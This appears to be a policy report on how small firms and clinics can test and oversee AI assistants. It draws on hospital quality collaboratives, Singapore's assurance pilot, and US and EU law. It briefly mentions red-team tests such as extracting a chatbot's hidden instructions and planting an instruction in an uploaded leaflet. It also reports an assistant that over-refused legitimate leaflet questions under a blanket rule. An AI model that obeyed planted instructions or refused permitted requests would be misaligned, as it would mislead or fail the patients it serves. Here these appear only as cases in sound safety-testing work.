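In many of the other units, staff thought they had already solved the problem, and in any given month almost two-thirds of the units in the programme reported no infections. The English units also had less contact with each other, and such contact seems to have mattered in Michigan. Each group had two training events, and the organisers dropped the conference calls because few people joined. A government agency ran the programme, and some staff feared that officials would use the figures to shame them.

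The programme intended staff to use the checklist during insertions, but only two of the 17 units did so consistently. Yet the researchers saw staff following most of the precautions in all 19 units, including the two outside the programme. The precautions prevent infections regardless of why staff take them, and a collaborative is only one way to get staff to take them.

### When collaboratives work

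Wells and colleagues noticed that the successful collaboratives generally dealt with simple practices, backed by strong evidence, in areas where hospitals clearly fell short. Organisers also need a measure that means the same thing everywhere. The cases provide some support for each of these conditions.

The five catheter precautions are simple enough for one ward to adopt within weeks. Managing HIV or childhood asthma involves many decisions over several years, and the collaboratives on those conditions had no detectable effect.

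Collaboratives face fewer disputes when strong evidence supports the practices they recommend. *What is quality in long covid care?* notes that collaboratives are widely assumed to succeed to the extent that they put high-quality research into practice. Some English consultants resisted Matching Michigan because it recommended hats and masks, for which they thought the evidence was poor. That small dispute made it harder for local leaders to win support for the rest of the programme.

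People have more reason to change when they can see that they are doing badly. The English unit that transformed discovered this about itself, while many others saw only zeros in their data. Zamboni and colleagues found one study in which hospitals that started out worse improved more, but they consider the evidence on this and other conditions weak.

A shared measure lets teams compare themselves. Matching Michigan gave its units detailed definitions, but they still differed in how often they took blood cultures, the laboratory tests that detect bloodstream infections. Among 17 units that the evaluators checked, the number ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient days. A unit that tests less will find fewer infections and may look safer than it is. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes a national surveillance system that England has since set up to make such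 figures more consistent.

These conditions are hypotheses, because reviewers mostly identified them by looking back at what had succeeded. The 44-hospital trial counts against them. The collaborative made no difference there, even though giving an antibiotic at the right time before surgery is simple, well supported and easy to measure.

### AI safety practices and the four conditions

The table applies the conditions to some of the tasks on the appointment firm's list. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has run a controlled study of an AI safety collaborative.

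| Practice | Is it simple? | Is the evidence strong? | Can a firm see the gap? | Is there a shared measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the assistant can open | Fairly | Yes: it cannot reveal records that it cannot reach | Yes, by listing its permissions | Number of permissions it does not need |
| Being able to switch the assistant off | Yes | Yes, a drill shows whether it works | Yes, in one drill | Minutes until patients are back on the telephone |
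| Passing messages about symptoms to staff | The rule is, but the clinic must staff it | Plausible, but untested | Yes, with test messages | Share passed on, and time until somebody reads them |
| Reading a sample of real conversations | Yes | Plausible, but untested | Yes, if nobody does it | Share read, though not how carefully |
| Red teaming | No | It finds faults, but its effect on harm is unknown | Only once somebody has tried | Only if all firms face the same attacks |

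The first two practices are the best candidates for a first collaborative because firms could learn from each other without having to debate the science. At the opening session, a firm could discover that it needs three hours to switch its assistant off while another firm needs four minutes, and ask how the other firm does it.

Red teaming meets the conditions least well. A collaborative could still help with part of it by focusing on one kind of failure and giving every firm the same test. The organisers should also provide some training first, because firms that have never tested a product may have little to teach each other.

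### A cycle at the appointment firm

Suppose the appointment firm joins a collaborative of companies that make assistants for clinics, and the topic is medical advice. The assistant should answer questions that the clinic's leaflets cover, such as whether to eat before a blood test. It should pass all other medical questions to the clinic's staff.

**Plan.** The team writes 200 test messages that the assistant should pass on, such as "can I stop my tablets before the scan?" The current version gives advice in reply to 24 of them (12%). A programmer proposes a new instruction, "Never answer a medical question", and predicts it will halve the failures.

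**Do.** The team adds the instruction to a copy of the assistant that no patient uses, then sends the copy the same 200 messages. The copy fails on 9 of them, or 4.5%.

**Study.** The team first checks whether the improvement could be luck, since a model's answers vary. Of the 19 messages whose result changed, 17 went from failure to success and 2 from success to failure. If the instruction had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. So the instruction almost certainly reduced failures on these messages.

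The team then checks whether the assistant now refuses legitimate requests by sending it 100 questions that the leaflets answer. The old version refused 3 of them, and the new one refuses 19. If the firm's clinics receive 200 requests for advice and 1,000 leaflet questions a month, the change would prevent about 15 wrong answers and turn away about 160 more patients. Without an answer, some of those patients might eat breakfast before a blood test that requires fasting.

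**Act.** The team rejects the instruction and begins a second cycle with a narrower one. The assistant must now answer only if a leaflet contains the answer, quote the leaflet, and pass everything else to staff. In this cycle it fails on 11 of the 200 messages and refuses 4 of the 100 legitimate questions.

That looks much better, but the team wrote both instructions after reading the 24 failures and may have fixed little else. So it asks a receptionist to write 200 new messages and tests both versions on them. The original fails on 26 and the revision on 15. The revision still does better, though by a little less than it first seemed. The firm then tries it at one clinic for a week before updating the rest.

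The work before the clinic trial might take two or three days, whereas a hospital trying to lower its infection rate has to wait for months of patient data. A collaborative for AI firms could therefore hold its learning sessions much closer together, and it would need to, because a model may change several times in 15 months.

### Separating the collaborative from better models

The background trend is unusually strong in AI because labs keep releasing new models. Suppose the average failure rate of firms in the collaborative fell from 12% to 5% in a year, and they all switched to a newer model during that time. The organisers could easily credit the collaborative with a drop that the newer model may have caused, which is the kind of mistake a simple before-and-after study would have made in England.

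Firms can run last year's instructions on this year's model, whereas hospitals cannot treat last year's patients again. If that combination fails 8% of the time, the new model accounts for four of the seven percentage points and the firms' changes account for the other three.

However, the firms might have made those changes without the collaborative. Giving firms random starting dates, like those in the New York trial of practice facilitation, would help to show whether the collaborative caused the changes.

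The firms also need a common test. If each wrote its own test messages, the firm with the easiest messages would look safest, much as an intensive-care unit looks safer if it takes few blood cultures. The organisers could write one set for all the firms, keep half of it secret so that firms can't tailor their products to it, and replace the messages regularly. They should report refusals of legitimate requests alongside the failures, because otherwise an assistant that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

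A common test only makes sense for similar products, and the firms that make those are usually competitors.

### Whether rivals can share their failures

Even hospitals are wary of showing each other their mistakes. Zamboni and colleagues report that some feared for their reputations and that others left the sharing to their partners. In a Canadian collaborative, intensive-care units were under pressure to centralise their services, and hospitals used the meetings mainly to find out about potential competitors. Carter, Ozieranski and colleagues (2014), in *How collaborative are quality improvement collaboratives*, note that evaluators have paid little attention to research on how organisations co-operate, although collaboratives depend on co-operation.

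Software suppliers have more to lose from sharing their test results than most hospitals do. If a clinic learns that the appointment firm's assistant gave medical advice in reply to 12% of test messages, it may choose a supplier that has never measured how often its own assistant does this.

Suppose ten firms have each found one fault that the other nine have missed. Describing a fault for the others costs a firm $1,000 in staff time, and each description is worth $300 to every firm that receives it. If every firm shares, each gains $1,700 (nine descriptions at $300, less its own cost). But a firm that stays silent while the others share gains $2,700. Each firm therefore has an incentive to stay silent, and if they all do, none of them gains anything.

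The organisers can remove this temptation by sending each month's descriptions only to firms that have contributed one. A firm then gains $1,700 if it contributes and nothing if it doesn't. Somebody would have to check that the contributions describe real faults, since a firm could otherwise send in something trivial.

The arrangement still fails if firms think sharing is too risky. If a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its description will leak and cost it a contract worth $20,000 in profit, sharing adds an expected cost of $2,000, and the firm expects to lose $300 by taking part. If better confidentiality lowers the chance to 2%, the firm expects to gain $1,300 and shares.

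Health care offers some ways to lower that chance. The Michigan collaborative showed its units each other's infection rates without naming the hospitals. The Vermont Oxford Network, which links more than 400 newborn intensive-care units, sends each member a confidential report on its own results. However, removing names may not be enough in a group of four or five AI firms, because members could guess which firm was which from a product's size or features.

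Firms can often share what they learned from a failure without revealing the details that would damage them. The appointment firm could report that a blanket ban on medical questions made its assistant refuse to explain the clinic's own leaflets, and that quoting the leaflets worked better, without revealing its failure rate or naming the clinic. If a fault is exploitable, the firm should fix it before describing it to anyone except the lab or other suppliers who need to act. The group should not discuss prices or customers, to avoid breaking competition law.

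Whatever the members promise each other, a firm still has to tell the affected clinics about a fault that has put patients at risk.

Firms will also consider who receives their results. An out-of-state university and the state's hospital association ran the Michigan project, and its leaders included people who had worked in intensive care. Some English staff distrusted Matching Michigan because it came from a government agency. A regulator that ran a collaborative for AI firms would probably hear about fewer failures than a university would, unless it could credibly promise not to punish firms for reporting them. A trade association might win firms' trust more easily, but it would have a reason to publish only good results.

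## Advice and shared testing programmes for AI deployers

The Health AI Partnership is a group of US health organisations coordinated by Duke University. It excluded regulators, journalists and AI software suppliers from its first workshop, in February 2023, because it wanted its members to speak openly about what had gone wrong. Participants could share the lessons but not who had said what, and they had to keep their criticism constructive (Sendak, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*).

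Two organisations presented AI models that they had built and used themselves, and 77 people discussed how to tell whether such a model would widen health inequalities. In a survey afterwards, 30 of them rated how safe they had felt sharing their experiences at an average of 4.63 out of 5. Anyone who had felt uneasy may not have answered, but the presenters, who had the most to lose, gave a 5.

The partnership turned the discussion into a procedure for checking AI tools for inequality. Sendak and colleagues concede that most health organisations could not afford the staff and data the procedure requires. Meetings of this kind suit hospitals that already employ data scientists. The partnership set up a mentoring programme for the others.

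### Hubs and spokes

Philanthropists funded the Practice Network, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025. Its organisers modelled it partly on the Regional Extension Centers, which had advised doctors on electronic records. The participants were one community hospital and four federally qualified health centres, which are publicly funded clinics for people with little money or insurance. Each wanted to introduce a particular AI tool for the first time. Two chose AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The other three chose tools that predict missed appointments, warn of sepsis, or detect diabetic eye disease in photographs.

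In this hub-and-spoke design, the five organisations were the spokes. The hubs were organisations with experience to share, and Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) counts ten of them besides the partnership. They included large health systems, a law firm, a supplier of electronic records and a community group. The partnership wrote a plan for each spoke, covering the steps from buying the tool to monitoring it in use, and found hubs that could help with each step.

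The design uses several advisers because no single one has all the expertise needed. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool might learn from a university hospital that already uses one, and ask a law firm who is liable if the tool misses a case. The spokes had monthly office hours with the Mayo Clinic and the law firm DLA Piper, regular calls with mentors from Kaiser Permanente, and sessions for comparing notes with other spokes.

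Each spoke still needs people to act on the advice. Gulamali and colleagues, many of whom work for the partnership or its members, recommend a team with a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a committed clinician and a senior executive. A small clinic may have to find most of these skills in two or three people. Center for Care Innovations' *Navigating the AI Landscape for the Safety Net* summarises a webinar at which Corinne Stroum of the SCAN health plan said that most organisations do not need a dedicated AI team. She suggested training the staff who already handle IT, contracts, compliance and security.

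### What held up the Arizona clinics

North Country HealthCare runs 13 small clinics across northern Arizona. Many of its clinicians were already using free AI tools, including ChatGPT, and teaching themselves from online tutorials. Jennifer Cortes, one of its doctors, wanted them to use an approved AI scribe instead, with some rules for using it. The obstacles she met had little to do with AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’*.

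North Country's clinics had trouble connecting to the internet almost every day. The supplier of their electronic records was ending support for the version they used, so they had to move to a new system, which would take about a year. The organisation's chief information officer and compliance director left. When the remaining staff began to write rules for AI, they found that their general rules for handling data were not in order and had to work on those first. North Country was also short of money and feared cuts to Medicaid, which supplied almost half of its revenue.

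Mentors could review documents and suggest an order for the work, but they could not repair the internet connection or replace the compliance director. Cortes still planned to start a pilot in May 2025, after a short delay. In *The Little Clinic That Could*, a later Health AI Partnership session, she and a colleague described how they had pursued the scribe at the Kingman clinic and built an AI oversight system from scratch.

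San Ysidro Health in California had tried AI once before it joined. Its vice president, Sonia Tucker, told a conference, "We were not ready. It wasn't the vendor, it was us" (Stewart, 2025, *HIMSS Forum Reveals how Under-resourced Health Systems Plan to Use AI*). Only 47% of its patients with diabetes were getting their eyes checked for damage. Before the second attempt, the organisation had to win over its chief executive and set rules for AI and data.

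A software firm such as the appointment firm has a working internet connection and staff who can read a technical manual but, like North Country, it depends on a few people. If the one programmer who has worked with an adviser leaves, the firm may lose most of what it learned.

### Three pilots and 1,600 health centres

By the end of the programme, three of the five organisations had piloted their tools, and the other two expected to do so by the end of 2025. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation also reports a 53% increase in the organisations' knowledge of AI, with 89% of the teams rating their knowledge as medium or high. The 89% must refer to individual people, since there were only five teams. Both figures rely on participants' ratings of their own knowledge. The programme also had no comparison group, and many people were learning about AI anyway during that period.

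Some of the changes relate more directly to safety. The participants had struggled to interpret suppliers' figures, so the hubs helped them choose their own measures of accuracy and record how things worked before they introduced the tool. All five decided to tell patients when they used AI, and several asked patients about their worries first. Most started with no process for overseeing AI and set up teams to do it.

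A better test of the programme would measure how many errors the new tools made and whether staff caught them. The published results come from the organisers. In October 2025, Gulamali and colleagues wrote that an independent evaluation was under way but its findings were not yet available.

Even if the evaluation is favourable, five organisations is a small number. Mark Sendak, who helped lead the partnership, told Fierce Healthcare that the country has 1,600 community health centres and more than 6,000 hospitals, and estimated that over 90% of them lack the expertise and infrastructure for AI. At five a year, reaching all the health centres alone would take 320 years.

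Gulamali and colleagues hope that spokes will later become hubs. If every organisation that had received help trained one more each year, the number would double annually from 5 and pass 1,600 in the ninth year. But North Country had no compliance director, so it could hardly have mentored another clinic the following year. In Mozambique, farmers who attended a central course changed their own methods but had little effect on their neighbours.

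Existing networks offer a quicker route to advice and shared testing. Federally funded "health centre controlled networks" already provide groups of clinics with shared computer services and advice. One network, run by the non-profit OCHIN, supports centres that use six different record systems. It began a three-year cycle with more than 50 staff in August 2025 (OCHIN, 2025). The same month, the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health organisations and technology companies, announced a partnership with the national association of community health centres. Healthcare Dive reports that the partners planned a curriculum for clinics and a certificate for suppliers. The coalition also wants the networks to become hubs for AI technology and oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare.

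In Massachusetts, the network publishes a list of AI suppliers that several health centres in the state already use. Mass League, the association behind the network, says these suppliers offer low prices, trial periods or a promised return. The list saves each clinic from having to search for suppliers itself. It would do more for safety if it also included the error rates found by clinics already using these suppliers.

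Shared purchasing could lower prices too. CHCF (2025), a Californian health foundation, reports that AI products priced per use or per visit are too expensive for these clinics, and that few clinics can afford expert staff to oversee the products. A bulk discount would help only with the price of the products.

The people who give the advice are also in demand. Sendak left Duke after 11 years to run Vega Health, a company that aims to bring AI tools from Duke and elsewhere to community and rural hospitals. It raised $5 million in its first eight months and completed one installation. The company may reach hospitals that a charity could not afford to help, but it earns money when a hospital adopts a tool, so a mentor with nothing to sell can more easily advise against adopting one.

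### Capacity before compliance

Gulamali and colleagues want governments to pay for this kind of help before enforcing duties to test AI locally. They argue that applying the same rule to every hospital would widen the gap between rich and poor ones, because hospitals are not equally able to follow it.

They support this with the history of electronic records and of telehealth (medical care by telephone or video). The share of doctors whose practices offered telehealth rose from 25.1% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2022, while federally funded centres gave advice. But the pandemic had closed waiting rooms, and Medicare had begun to pay for far more remote visits, so the rise is weak evidence that the advice worked. With electronic records, the advisers arrived at about the same time as the standards and payments. That timing supports offering help alongside requirements at least as well as it supports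 offering help before them.

The authors also have an interest in the outcome. They include employees of law firms and of Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, and propose public funding for hubs of these kinds. That is a reason to look for support from people who would not receive the money, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The main objection is that patients are at risk while their clinics learn. Many of these patients are poor or live far from another clinic, so they cannot easily go elsewhere. Whether they would be safer with a strict rule depends on how often an untested tool fails.

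Suppose a supplier offers a hospital a tool that would prevent two serious injuries a year if it works there and cause five a year if it does not. Let p be the chance that it works. If the hospital uses the tool without a test, the expected number of injuries prevented each year is

2p − 5(1 − p).

If p is 80%, this comes to 0.6, so a rule that keeps the tool out leaves patients slightly worse off. If p is 60%, it comes to −0.8, and the rule leaves them better off. The two policies do equally well when p is 5/7, or about 71%. An accurate test is better than either, because the hospital then uses the tool only if it works. Testing prevents 1.6 injuries a year when p is 80% and 1.2 when p is 60%.

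Both sides should therefore want to pay for tests. They disagree about what hospitals may do before the tests are done, and the answer can differ between tools. A doctor can correct an AI scribe's draft before signing it, although a tired doctor may miss an invented treatment. When a sepsis tool fails to flag a patient, there is no output to correct, so there is a stronger case for requiring a local test before the tool is first used.

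A strict rule also has less effect than it seems to if people are already using AI without permission. North Country's clinicians were using free tools before their employer had approved any. If the organisation had forbidden a scribe until it could test it thoroughly, they might have kept using ChatGPT. They would also have kept using it if the organisation had delayed every rule.

Some duties require so little work that they could be imposed at once. Any clinic can keep a list of the AI tools it uses, tell patients about them, name somebody who can switch them off and report serious errors. Statistical tests of the tools on local patients' data could become compulsory later, when clinics can get help with them. Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* similarly combines duties with support. It asks policymakers to clarify what they expect of health organisations, reward investment in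 safety and let institutions share information about errors and near misses.

In April 2024 the US health department finalised a rule that makes health organisations legally liable for discrimination that results from their use of AI. A clinic that cannot test its AI for bias therefore already risks being held liable.

### Seventeen products and sixteen testing firms

In Singapore, specialists tested deployers' products instead of advising the owners over a year. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology agency, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot included 17 deployers and 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States.

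Every product had to use at least one large language model and be in use already or about to be. The testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the whole product, not only the model underneath it. They looked at how the product behaved and did not check whether its owner had the right paperwork. Sixteen of the 17 products were already in use, seven of them by a limited group of users.

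Each organisation began by naming the risks that worried it most. Inaccurate or incomplete answers were the top concern, followed by breaches of industry-specific rules and by harmful content. The table gives examples from the AI Verify Foundation (2025) report on the pilot.

| Product | Risk | What the testers measured or tried |
|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused questions that it should have answered |
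| MIND Interview's tool for screening job applicants | Unfair bias | Success rates of different groups, by sex and race |
| Tookitaki's assistant for money-laundering investigators | Inaccurate reports | Whether amounts, dates and names were present and correct |
| Changi General Hospital's summaries of medical reports | Wrong facts or wrong advice on follow-up | Performance on historical data |
| A manufacturer's internal chatbot | Leaks of trade secrets | Attempts to extract secrets or the product's hidden instructions |

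MIND Interview's testers used the impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by another's. If the tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75. A low ratio does not prove the tool is unfair, since the applicants may differ in other ways, but the firm can use it to decide what to investigate.

The testers seldom used ready-made benchmarks, which suit faults that look similar in every product, such as insults or leaks of personal data. A ready-made benchmark cannot show whether a chatbot has read a bank's internal rules correctly, because nobody outside the bank has written questions about those rules. Few of the organisations had enough old records to test with, so the testers often had to invent realistic cases. To test a road-safety chatbot, the firm Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot was supposed to use. Another tester,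 Resaro, took 100 ordinary queries from Tookitaki, removed values and added errors to see when the assistant would fail.

### How the testers judged the answers

Human reviewers were the most trusted judges of the product's answers, but they are slow, so most of the pairs also used a second language model to score the answers. That model can score thousands of answers in an hour, but it also makes mistakes.

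People can correct for those mistakes if they score a sample of the same answers themselves. Suppose the sample shows that the model catches a share d of the bad answers and wrongly marks a share f of the good ones as bad. If the true share of bad answers is t, the model will mark a share

m = dt + f(1 − t)

as bad, and so

t = (m − f) / (d − f).

If the judge model catches 80% of bad answers, wrongly marks 5% of good ones as bad and marks 8% of all answers as bad, the true share of bad answers is (8% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 4%. Without this correction, the firm would think its product fails twice as often as it does. With a more lenient judge, skipping the correction could hide half of the failures.

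The number of test cases limits what a good result can prove. Most testers used a few hundred, because they had spent much of their time deciding what to test. A product that passes all 300 of its tests could still fail about 1% of the time, since a product with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing them all. At that rate, an assistant that receives 10,000 messages a month would fail on about 100 of them.

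Testers also struggled to get access to the products. AI Verify Foundation reports that confidentiality rules kept them from seeing data, instructions and sometimes the application itself. Many could see the final answer but none of the steps that led to it, so they could not tell whether a chatbot had found the wrong document or misread the right one. Some testers did not want to publish their methods, which limited what other firms could learn.

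Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, counting the time of both sides. At the $75 an hour that the appointment firm's own programmer costs, a test would cost $3,750 to $7,500, which is below the $8,000 at which red teaming became worth buying. If an outside specialist did half of the hours at $200 each, the cost would be about $6,900 to $13,800, and the longer test would need a subsidy or an interested customer.

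### Who took part and what lasted

The foundation lists the participants' industry and location but not their size. At least eight of the 17 were clearly large: Standard Chartered, UOB, the drug company MSD, the technology firm NCS, Changi Airport, Changi General Hospital and two public agencies. Five others, including MIND Interview and Tookitaki, had built products for other businesses. These five occupy the same position in the supply chain as the appointment firm, although they may have many more staff.

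The pilot's participants had agreed to let outsiders attack their products, and the firms that most need testing are the least likely to agree to this. The pilot is therefore better evidence of how to test a product than of how to reach a small firm.

The organisers also could not tell whether the products became safer, because they chose not to ask for the test results. That choice probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it left the foundation unable to know how many faults the testers found, how many the owners repaired or whether anybody repeated the tests after an update. It could have learned some of this without seeing the faults, by asking each tester to try the same attacks six months later and report only whether fewer succeeded.

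The foundation continued the scheme as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox and presented 13 more pairs in May 2026. NCS, Changi General Hospital and Fourtitude.asia, which supplies customer-service chatbots, appear in both groups. Their return is a modest sign of lasting interest, since they probably would not have volunteered again if they had found the first test useless.

The second group of products looks riskier than the first, which was mostly tools for staff. It includes MangaChat, a chatbot that gives emotional support to children and young people, and a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital can ask about diagnosis and doses. Earlybird AI, an accounting product, uses agents that act by themselves. According to AI Verify Foundation, the Sandbox has supported tests of 30 applications so far. That matches the 17 from the pilot plus these 13, an average of two new products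 a month over about 15 months.

### The starter kit and accredited testers

A written guide can reach more firms than pairing can. After the pilot, Singapore's media and technology agency published a draft starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing AI applications. The draft covered four risks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. The second column shows what each might mean for the appointment firm.

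| Risk in the starter kit | A test for the appointment assistant |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (confident false answers) | Ask about opening hours that no leaflet mentions |
| Undesirable content | Ask which painkiller to take before a scan |
| Data disclosure | Pretend to be a doctor and ask for another patient's booking |
| Vulnerability to attack | Hide an instruction in a leaflet that the clinic uploads |

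This would give the firm a sensible start for a few days' work. But the list does not directly cover products that take actions. The assistant could pass all four tests and still cancel the wrong appointment, so the firm would need to add a fifth. The foundation also planned to build the guidelines into its free testing software, so that firms would not have to turn the advice into programs themselves.

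Besides a guide, participants in the pilot had asked for training, chances to compare experiences, common standards and a way to recognise competent testers. Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained that testing was costly and complex for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets.

In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing firms, which should help small firms that cannot tell a good tester from a bad one. Several testers from the Sandbox, including AIDX, Resaro and PwC, have shown interest. Accreditation does not address Miailhe's complaint about cost, and could raise costs if accredited testers charge more.

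### Subsidised test sites in Europe

In 2023 the European Commission and EU member states began to fund four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where firms can test AI systems. The facilities serve health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, and have a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. Small firms can get their services at reduced prices.

Each facility is a network of laboratories, hospitals, farms or factories in several countries. The maker of a weeding robot can test it in a real field, where mud covers the camera and the crop is taller than the weeds. Few small firms could arrange such a test on their own, and no free download can replace it. The subsidy also makes the most sense for this kind of testing, because many firms can share one expensive site.

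The appointment firm would gain more from an introduction to a clinic, where receptionists could spend a day trying to confuse the assistant, than from access to a field or factory. A network that includes hospitals is well placed to arrange that introduction. But a facility can help only the firms that apply to it. A founder who thinks the lab has already made the model safe will not look for a test site, even a free one. An adviser who visits might change the founder's mind.

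Firms can also use a subsidised facility as much for a product's commercial development as for its safety. For example, farmers mainly want to know whether a weeding robot kills weeds. Organisers could not separate the two purposes by counting the firms that use the facilities. They would have to record which tests were meant to find harm and what each firm changed as a result.

### American proposals for an AI extension service

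Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, has proposed a Smith-Lever Act for AI, named after the 1914 law that put farm advisers in American counties. The idea is attractive because the offices and the universities behind them already exist. An AI version would need different advisers, who can test chatbots, and researchers who pass on new faults as soon as they find them.

Two bills in Congress are less ambitious. The AI for Mainstreet Act would have Small Business Development Centers, a national network of publicly funded advice offices, help small firms evaluate and use AI. The House passed its version in January 2026. The Small Business AI Training Act, from Senators Jerry Moran and Maria Cantwell, would have the Department of Commerce and the Small Business Administration develop AI training for small firms in subjects such as accounting, marketing and exporting. Either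 bill will have to be reintroduced if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

Both bills are mainly about AI adoption. An adviser who helps a shop choose an AI tool may well teach it a useful safety lesson, such as keeping customers' data out of a free chatbot. But neither bill is designed to pay for tests of the products that small firms build and sell, so the appointment firm could take a course that improves its marketing plan without getting its assistant tested.

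The two aims can also conflict. Suppose an adviser visits ten clinics, helps seven to introduce a sound AI tool and persuades three to drop a bad one. A programme that counts adoptions would rate this adviser below a colleague who let all ten go ahead. Gulamali and colleagues see the same danger. They ask governments to judge such programmes by safe and effective use, and to give credit when clinics rightly decide not to buy a tool.

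## Requirements from laws, customers, insurers and investors

A founder who sees no problem will not sign up for a course or a subsidised test. A law, a contract or an insurance policy can still influence that founder, because it changes what the firm loses by doing nothing (s in the adoption inequality) or gains by doing the work (m). So far, the best-known American AI safety laws impose almost no requirements on small firms.

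### Laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

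According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits.

New York's RAISE Act will use almost the same thresholds from January 1, 2027, but will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers, so the definition excludes the appointment firm and its clinics.

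California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too and new legislation might then be needed. The law already has a gap, because whether it covers a developer depends on how much computing power that developer itself has used. A team of three that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards with a little fine-tuning seems to have no duties under the law.

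### The EU's rules for particular uses

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the EU AI Act as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The law's high-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging whether people can repay a loan, and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A two-person firm that sells software for one of these uses will have to manage its risks, document how it works, keep logs, test its accuracy and let a person oversee it. A deployer will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and report serious incidents.

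The appointment assistant probably falls outside this group as long as it only books visits and answers questions from leaflets. The firm must still make sure patients know they are talking to a machine. If the firm let the assistant sort emergency patients by urgency, the full set of duties would apply.

The act also helps small firms get information. Since August 2025, companies that sell general-purpose models have had to tell downstream developers what a model is for, how to build it into a product, what uses they forbid and what kinds of data they trained it on. The information must enable developers to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. This addresses poor documentation, one of the two biggest obstacles in Gao and colleagues' survey. But the list of required items does not include safety test results, and most free open-weight models are exempt.

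Small firms can submit simpler technical documents, and they pay lower fees for compulsory checks and face smaller maximum fines. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small firm the limit is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that amendments in 2026 extended the simpler documents and lower limits on fines to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized.

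With a low ceiling on fines, a firm that could save €100,000 by ignoring the rules would come out ahead even after paying the largest fine. Regulators can also order a product off the market, which would probably worry the firm more.

Another form of support is the regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the act, but it remains liable for any harm. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that every member state must now set up a sandbox by August 2, 2027, and that the Commission's AI Office may run one for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies.

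Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which postponed them, came into force six days earlier. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties for stand-alone systems now start on December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the changes affect deployers as well as developers.

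ACT (2026), a technology trade group, had complained that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, and it welcomed the amendments for addressing several of its concerns. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only postponed its excessive demands without fixing them. The delay does leave time to help small firms first and enforce the rules afterwards, as Gulamali and colleagues recommend, but it will achieve little if those firms get no help before the new dates.

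### Utah's acne prescriptions

In its regulatory sandbox, Utah agrees not to enforce a particular rule against a company for a limited time, and in return the company accepts safeguards specific to its product.

Nolla Health sells an app that prescribes acne treatments, which in Utah normally requires a licensed clinician. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company 12 months in which its AI system may issue first prescriptions. Adults answer questions and scan their faces from five angles. The system can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments, and must refuse or refer cases outside its limits, such as severe acne or pregnancy.

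Physicians check less as cases accumulate. The table is based on ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's own description.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
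| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the system must agree with physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes much the same scheme. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different version, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

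The company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. It must carry insurance for the AI system's errors or set aside its own money to cover them. It cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Without these conditions, a waiver of the rules could have freed the company from the cost of a mistake.

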